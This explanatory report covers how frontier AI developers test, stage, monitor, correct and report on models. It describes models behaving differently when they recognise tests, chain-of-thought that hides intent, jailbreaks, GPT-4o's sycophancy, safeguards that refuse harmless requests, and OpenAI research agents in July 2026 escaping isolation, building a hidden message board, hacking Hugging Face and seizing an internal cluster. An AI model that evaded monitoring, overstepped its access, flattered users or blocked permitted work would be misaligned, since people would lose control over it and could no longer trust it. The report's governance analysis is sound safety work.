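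Outside testers may think of attacks that the company's staff missed, and they have less reason to hope that testing finds no problems. Google DeepMind (2025) names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts it works with to test its models, including Gemini 3. Anthropic had METR test how far Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own.

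The company has to decide which version outside testers get, for how long, and whether they can switch the safeguards off. A week with a heavily filtered model may show them very little beyond how the filter behaves. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI reviewer criticises the company for promising to involve outsiders only "as needed", without explaining when, in what role or with what information. Some evaluators now work inside the companies, an arrangement relevant to verification.

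Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model and write down why. A useful record includes the exact version tested, the results, the safeguards, any remaining doubts and the name of the person who approved the release. Staff need to know which version they tested to tell whether the results still apply after an update. Before deploying a model that reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind requires and reviews a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then judged them sufficient.

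### When an update needs new tests

Companies update their models too often to repeat every test each time. They can instead retest on a schedule, after a jump in ability, or when the model's circumstances change. In its 2023 advice, the UK government listed fine-tuning and access to new tools as possible reasons to reassess a model. New tools can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

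A company can also rely partly on an earlier assessment of a stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic also checked Opus 5 for new signs of misalignment, which is necessary because a model that is weaker overall could still be more dangerous in one respect.

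Google's September 2025 framework required a risk assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model needed another assessment if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google would look for such changes with general tests of coding, reasoning and other skills.

### The Deep Think dispute

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This was a large improvement even on an earlier preview of Deep Think, which scored 45.1% while spending about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) covered only benchmarks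 in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, and contained no safety results.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

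A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and described it in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* as "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think results. On its own, the model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The Midas Project complained that people had apparently been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

Google's first answer is hard to defend. Under its framework, general performance was a sign that a model might need reassessing, and a jump from 45.1% to 84.6% is a material increase on any ordinary reading. The framework did allow Google to skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", but an assessment of Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence about a system built on a newer model. By contrast, Google gave the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a full safety review in 2025 because of "exceptional differences"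 from previous models, as The Decoder reported.

The second answer is stronger, because if the additional evaluations amounted to a full risk assessment and Google finished them before launch, it did what its framework required. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below every critical level and, outside cyber, below every alert threshold. In cyber tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computing. The card dates these results only to February 2026, so readers cannot tell whether the results came before or after the Deep Think launch. The tests Google later described give no sign that the release was dangerous, but for a week outsiders had no results to judge it by.

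In remarks reproduced in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that critics had missed the larger problem that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get more from existing models than Deep Think offered. He thought developers should therefore test each model from the start with, say, $1,000 of computing and good scaffolding. A new mode that only used more computing would then rarely need new tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the post, answered that if Google's scaffolding was noticeably better than what outsiders could build, it needed its own tests. Brown's proposal is a good one for future models, but it does not settle this case, because the update also included a new underlying model.

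In April, Google changed its rule for assessing later versions of a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now requires a full assessment only if the new version has materially greater capabilities and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Staff may run lighter versions of the main tests to decide whether a full assessment is needed. They may also skip it for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, with approval through the company's internal governance.

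The new rule avoids a full round of tests after an improvement that doesn't affect how dangerous the model is. However, the February complaint would have been harder to make under the April wording, because an outsider can see a benchmark score double but not what Google believes about its own risk argument.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing before release assumes that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 records of conversations and coding sessions into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Among the closed models compared from each of three companies, the newest scored highest. Because the study asked the models directly, the scores measure whether they can spot a test, not how often they consider it unprompted.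 The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic.

Some models say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this suspicion so often.

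It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, while introducing such reasoning led to less. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one run, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing two models' awareness of being tested did not increase the bias it measured.

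The evidence is mixed, but strong enough to weaken confidence that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in real use. Bad behaviour in tests is still a reason to investigate, although a model might misbehave because it has worked out that nothing is at stake. Running more tests will not fix the problem. If Marlow behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 300,000 clean results would not show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

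Li and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside each test's results, how easily models can recognise it as a test. Developers can also make tests more realistic, and those with access to a model's internal workings can try suppressing its awareness of being tested and running the test again. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in tests that gave it the opportunity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried in 56% of them. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, the company added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

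## Choosing who gets access, and in what order

Once Marlow has passed its tests, its developer has to decide who can use it. Opening a model to more people usually makes it harder for the developer to see what each of them does and to withdraw access. The order matters because a company can move from a closed service to open weights, but not back.

### What the company can see and undo

A company has the most control over a model while only its own staff use it, because it can log every request and stop any task. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of GPT-6 Astra, monitored every use in which the model had tools, and alerted staff who could shut a job down. It also restricted internal access at first, then let engineers use Astra widely as a coding agent. Such limits can disrupt the staff's own work, since OpenAI paused any work that did not comply. Internal use can still harm outsiders,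 as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented that incident, which suggests that its models had weaker protection inside the company than outside.

If Marlow's developer admits a few dozen outside organisations, it knows who they all are and can set security conditions, review how they use the model and cut off any that break the terms. But it cannot take back what an organisation has already learned, such as a flaw in somebody else's software. The organisations left off the list have to defend themselves with weaker tools.

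A paid interface lets in more customers, but the model stays on the company's servers. The company can check identities, limit how fast customers send requests, filter the replies and close accounts. It sees less of what some business customers do, because their contracts stop it from storing their data. One account may belong to an app with thousands of users. OpenAI lets such customers label each user's traffic so that OpenAI can block one person without shutting down the whole app. A customer who has already obtained a working attack program from the model still has it after the company closes the account.

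With general availability, anyone can sign up, and a person whose account the company closes can try again under another name. The company therefore has to filter everyone's requests, and its filters will refuse some harmless ones. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra's safeguards, the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

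After publishing a model's weights, the developer sees little of how people use it beyond what they choose to share. The developer can attach a licence. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes a restrictive one on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A licence might influence a business with lawyers, but it is unlikely to stop someone planning a cyberattack. Companies that host the model for others can still monitor their own customers, though a customer whom one host turns away can look for another. Legitimate users need nobody's approval, but weaker control leaves other people more exposed to harm from misuse.

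### How Partnership on AI varies its advice

Partnership on AI sorts models into three classes. Specialised models, such as music generators, have narrow abilities and less potential for harm. The second class includes chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. Frontier models go well beyond current abilities or meet another criterion, such as being able to run commands or act directly in the world. Almost any modern coding agent counts as a frontier model because it can run commands. A provider unsure which class applies should choose the more capable one.

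The provider then chooses a type of release: closed development, restricted access, open access, or a research release, which demonstrates an idea and is not meant as a finished product. A company that is opening a model gradually chooses the type that fits its current stage and returns to the guidance as its plans progress.

The checklists differ most clearly on withdrawing a model. For a frontier model with restricted access, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) asks the provider to set criteria in advance for restricting the model to fewer uses, suspending it while fixing a problem, or retiring it permanently. For a general-purpose model with open weights, it also recommends a withdrawal policy, but the policy can only cover matters such as when to stop hosting the model, change its licence or end support, because copies that other people have downloaded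 will keep working.

The advice also depends on how capable the model is. The developer of an open music generator need only consider light monitoring of user feedback, while the developer of an open general-purpose model should watch public forums for signs of misuse and give people a clear way to report it.

The advice has gaps where companies now need it. Partnership on AI's checklist for frontier models in closed development has no section on what to do after deployment. This omission is reasonable for a prototype, but less so for an agent that staff use every day. There is also no detailed checklist for frontier models with open weights. The nearest advice is in the open-access checklist, which recommends that developers of models with unusually advanced abilities start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and consider open release only once they are confident they can manage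 the risks.

### What staged access adds

Staged access means opening a model to users in stages. In 2019 OpenAI used the term "staged release" when it published the weights of its GPT-2 model over nine months, starting with less powerful versions. Companies now use the term more loosely for releases that begin with a small group of users.

One reason to release a model to a small group first is that real use can reveal rare faults that tests miss. Suppose Marlow makes a damaging mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 300 tasks has only about a 3% chance of revealing it. If 50 partners each run 1,000 similar tasks, they should encounter about five such mistakes, and the chance of encountering none is below 1%. The company will learn of these mistakes only if someone notices and reports them, but they will harm far fewer people than if the company had released Marlow to everyone.

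Staging can also give defenders a head start. If Marlow is good at finding software flaws, maintainers can use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get access to it. This works only for dangers that someone can reduce before the wider release.

The case against staging is that it adds little if the company's other protections are strong. A slow release mainly delays the benefits if testers have found out what Marlow can do, the company has left a safety margin, and its filters and monitors work. Most new models also improve only slightly on the last one, so the company already knows roughly how people will use them.

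This is a good argument against staging every release, but testing is rarely strong enough to make staging unnecessary, and some improvements are large. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* notes that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. By September 2026, Astra's average success rate on it was 59%. A company that relied on its experience with the previous year's models would have been badly prepared.

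One weakness of staging is that a vetted group contains few attackers. Fifty banks and software companies will probably not try to trick Marlow into attacking a power grid. A trial without incidents is good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about misuse, so the company still needs red-teamers to test for misuse. It also needs to decide beforehand what would make it postpone the next stage. If it has already announced a date for that stage, it will be under pressure to go ahead whatever the trial shows.

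### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

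Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

The aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that around 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The company then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder.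 If that estimate applied here, the partners had until some time between August and November to fix the flaws they found in April.

Organisations with access to Mythos Preview could find flaws faster than anyone could fix them, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck. Giving more organisations access would help only if they also used the model to write and test patches, as many partners had begun to do. Until patching caught up, the growing list of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for thieves.

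Restricting access also left most defenders without the model. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but even after the June expansion only about 200 would have this one. Some observers were sceptical of the approach, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, compares it to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2 in 2019. The maintainers of OpenBSD and the video software confirmed the problems by patching them, so the danger was real, although withholding a model because it is too powerful is also good publicity.

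In June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It had planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous model, a sensible way to find their faults. It later released models called Fable to the public, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted security and life-science organisations can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable. Safeguards now keep the most dangerous abilities from the public, so a serious failure in them would undo much of the protection that the restricted release provided.

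Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days to check for misuse. Some security customers who already had agreements against data storage can keep those agreements for now. The company may therefore have the least evidence about some of the customers with the fewest restrictions.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a model with similar abilities much more widely. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules. It also began monitoring every agent built on Astra, including during training.

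OpenAI took these steps before it was sure they were necessary. It did not announce that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after submitting it to the US government for review. The release came only 27 days after the August announcement.

The general release came with strict limits on cyber work. A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced tasks, and OpenAI planned to extend this to more defenders through an access level called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reviews each application and may turn it down. Individual members who don't turn on stronger account security get only standard access.

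In OpenAI's tests, Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program showing that attackers could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue it completed 92%. On tasks that simulated attacks to test a system's defences, Daybreak Blue raised the figure from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders need this help to work out which flaws to fix first, but attackers could use it too. A criminal might therefore find it easier to steal an approved account than to defeat the public filters, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts among the threats it plans for.

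This approach gave the public most of Astra's abilities without a long wait, but OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Defenders without approval face the heaviest restrictions. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the company set aside $1 billion for subsidised access, training and other support over six months. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and people who maintain open-source software. The subsidy shifts some of the cost of restriction to OpenAI, but it doesn't help defenders whose applications fail.

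The main risk is that OpenAI has put a Critical-rated model within reach of anyone who can get past its filters. In tests using jailbreaks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other filters to catch the rest. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and added defences against them before release. Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These results are encouraging, but attackers will have much longer to find jailbreaks than the testers did.

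OpenAI can at least tighten the filters or withdraw the model if the filters fail. But its decision contrasts sharply with Anthropic's statement three months earlier that it knew of no developer with good enough safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the technology had improved that much by September or OpenAI was willing to accept more risk.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro available through its apps and paid interface and promised to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. Anyone with the weights can run the model without Moonshot's filters, so the company tried to reduce the danger during training by removing material related to cyberattacks.

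Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, which means the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over that model. For an attacker who needs only one working exploit, a model that succeeds four times out of five is nearly as useful as one that succeeds nine times out of ten.

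Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, because a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, higher than the version Moonshot released but lower than the uncut one. Moonshot's reasoning is a marginal-risk argument that uses a competitor's model as the baseline, and that baseline rises whenever one company is less careful.

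Removing material from a model's training data is harder to undo than adding a filter, which a user can switch off. Someone would have to train the model on the missing material or give it tools to look it up. A well-resourced attacker could do either, and Moonshot could not stop them. The AI Security Institute has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

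Moonshot's timetable allowed up to twelve days between launching the hosted version and publishing the weights. In principle this was a staged release, and the company could watch for problems on its own service before publishing. But it had announced the deadline at launch, before it had learned anything from public use. Use on Moonshot's servers also could not show what people would do once they could modify the model themselves.

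Open weights do help defenders whom Anthropic or OpenAI might turn away. A hospital could use K3.1 Pro to check its software without applying for approval or sending its code to an AI company, if it had enough computing power to run a model with nearly three trillion parameters.

Open weights also let outsiders examine a model more freely than they can Mythos or Astra. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures before the weights came out. Researchers who have the weights can measure for themselves how well the model writes exploits. They still can't check the 90.5% that Moonshot reported, because that figure comes from a different version, trained without the cuts.

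## Monitoring a model in use, correcting it and reporting incidents

Some of the safeguards that protect Marlow in use check every request automatically, while others depend on staff noticing a pattern and having the authority to act on it.

### Safeguards that run during use

Suppose a customer asks Marlow how to make a nerve agent. An input filter can check the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter can check the reply before it reaches the customer. Most filters are classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to break the rules.

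Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) compares several ways to detect harmful text. A company can ask a language model whether the text is harmful, but running another model on every request costs money and slows the replies. A specially trained classifier takes longer to build, but it is usually cheaper to run and can stop a reply while Marlow is still writing it. A probe, which is a small program that checks the model's internal calculations for warning patterns, is cheaper still. It may catch a problem even when the text looks harmless, but the company generally has to retrain it for each new version of the model.

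Any filter involves a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose Marlow gets a million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless requests will raise about 1,095 alarms, only 95 of them real. Blocking all 1,095 replies might be acceptable, but closing the accounts behind them would punish about 1,000 innocent customers. Companies therefore tend to start with mild responses, such as blocking a reply or ending a session, and save account closures and calls to the police for stronger evidence. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than a classifier, but they are slow and may have to read private conversations.

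A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a dangerous task if an attacker splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads the steps over several accounts. A company can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations, but this requires keeping records that some customers would rather it didn't. Rate limits cap an account's hourly requests, which slows automated attacks and gives staff more time to notice them. Identity checks make it harder for one person to open several accounts.

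These measures mostly target dangerous users. When the danger comes from the model itself, a company can also monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out. But the Forum warns that more capable models may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning that conceals what they are doing.

### Four stages of a correction

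A company that finds a serious problem needs to be able to restrict the model quickly. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a process for this from cybersecurity.

In the first part, preparation, the company works out how its model might cause a catastrophe, what evidence will trigger a response and who can order one. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers, such as emergency services, that could suffer if the model suddenly became unavailable. Its contracts need to allow for such interruptions, because a promise of near-constant service could push the company to restore a dangerous model too soon.

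Next, staff monitor the model by collecting evidence from usage records, repeated tests, customer complaints, outside researchers and the press. They analyze this evidence to separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass serious incidents to someone who can act. Staff who see too many false alarms can start to ignore real incidents.

During execution, the company contains the damage and then tries to fix the cause. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with Marlow's help, closing the account may be enough. If the user has already circulated the design, it is too late to contain that incident, but the company can still stop other people from getting the same help. It should also alert the relevant authorities and any other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

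In the last part, recovery and follow-up, the company tests the repaired model, ideally with outside testers, before restoring access. It also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem and changes those checks.

The paper groups the possible restrictions into five types, which a company can combine:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only those it has approved in advance;
- capping the number of requests, users or apps;
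- removing or weakening a feature, such as customers' ability to retrain the model;
- prohibiting high-stakes uses or cutting off tools such as web browsing;
- shutting the model down, which can mean taking it off the market, cutting the power or deleting it.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows why the company should decide in advance who has the authority to shut a model down. A model begins hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night to get more computing power. When users mark more than 3% of its replies as unsatisfactory, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's leader shuts the model down anyway, because the response plan allows it. Toyota similarly let any worker on a production line stop it.

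O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these corrections work only on hosted models. Even then, withdrawing a model gets harder as more customers depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other businesses had built on either. A company that withdraws an established model may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

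### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to make a correction of this kind in spring 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of what happened.

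OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then monitored early use and feedback for two days. Many users complained that the chatbot praised almost any idea, and some reported that it supported outright delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm while it prepared a full reversal.

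On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. The first fix came a little over three days after the release began, and the withdrawal was complete after about five.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts. It later concluded that several changes to training had combined badly, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable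 answers.

The main failure was therefore in preparation. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not decided what evidence of it would stop a release. Withdrawing the update was comparatively easy because a familiar older version was ready to replace it. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, because it had not announced this one in advance.

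### The attack on Hugging Face

Millions of people could see what was wrong with GPT-4o. In July 2026, by contrast, dangerous behaviour by models that OpenAI was testing privately led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first company to notice the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training research models that it did not plan to release. The training used many agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks. In many of these experiments, the agents were not supposed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. On 12 May, an agent left a note for others in a shared internal software store, and the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, an agent had also used the store to reach the internet.

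One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board. The leaders handling the crash did not know the significance of what the first team had seen. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

In one of these, ExploitGym, models try to break into software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and their internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

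The agents found login credentials for Hugging Face left exposed online, and on 11 July they broke into its servers using these credentials and previously unknown software flaws. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in the Attorney General of California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The agents took a limited amount of private data and gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems. Some agents that came across the message board refused to take part. Others carried on for days after finding the answers they needed, because they had read that the test would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

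Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own networks, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The company linked it to the attack on Hugging Face the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

Accounts of how OpenAI found out differ slightly. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk by OpenAI that largely explains the difference. After investigating the activity on its network, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging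 Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's monitoring did detect a problem, but only eight days after the break-in, and OpenAI needed contact with Hugging Face to establish what the agents had done.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success at catching it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one.

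The company stopped the tests, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. In May and July, work had continued while nobody fully understood the warnings.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings in May or most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

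### What California and the EU require companies to report

OpenAI published a good deal about the incident, but California law probably did not require it to report anything. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to METR's guide to frontier AI regulations. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

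In the EU, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice adds deadlines that run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. These include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

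The two laws also define an incident differently. The EU wording below comes from DLA Piper (2025).

| | California: critical safety incident | EU: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Covers death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by unauthorised access to its weights | Covers death or serious harm to health, whether the incident causes it directly or indirectly |
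| Harm on a very large scale | Covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Sets no minimum number of victims or cost |
| Property and the environment | Covers property damage only if it is catastrophic | Covers serious harm to either |
| Critical infrastructure | Has no separate clause | Covers serious and irreversible disruption |
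| Fundamental rights | Has no separate clause | Covers breaches of EU obligations that protect them |
| Deception by a model | Covers some deception of the developer, even if it causes no harm | Has no separate clause |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies California's definition to the Hugging Face attack. Most of the definition requires actual physical injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused neither. The remaining clause covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

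They thought the attack might meet the first condition, although deception is hard to define. It arguably met the second, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not whether agents would attack a real company. The third was the most doubtful, since the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt. They were writing in July. OpenAI's August report revealed that agents had forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI, which strengthened the case on the first condition but did much less to settle the third.

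*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California, so their laws have the same gap.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though reporting is meant to bring such information to light. Even a mandatory report can contain little more than a date and a short summary. They want companies to report events that are surprising or reveal a security failure, even if no one was harmed. To avoid distracting staff in an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

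There may be many near misses. California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A law that mostly requires reports only after injuries would leave the state unaware of most near misses, even though knowing about them could help it prevent something worse. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and independent investigations of the most serious ones. It also suggests trying out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly. Without them, a company that looks hard for incidents could end up in more legal trouble than one that doesn't look.

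### Why a similar incident might escape the EU duty

OpenAI reported the attack to the European AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the AI Act covered it. The incident does not fit the definition perfectly. No one died, and OpenAI's account mentions no disruption to critical infrastructure. A company could more plausibly cite serious harm to property or, because the agents took private data, a breach of fundamental rights. The case for reporting is easier to make under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, because the attack was clearly a cybersecurity breach.

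But Bastians and Herbosch warn that the Act may not cover similar future incidents. One possible gap concerns unreleased models. Zhang Ying describes it in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the EU's first requests for information from AI companies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. A company could therefore argue that it has no duty to report an incident caused by a research prototype, however serious the damage.

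It would have been harder for OpenAI to argue that the duty did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

Andrš (2026) reads the law differently, arguing in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly, and that companies cannot assume it doesn't. But a reporting duty works best when staff can tell quickly whether it applies, and this uncertainty could leave them waiting for legal advice during an emergency.

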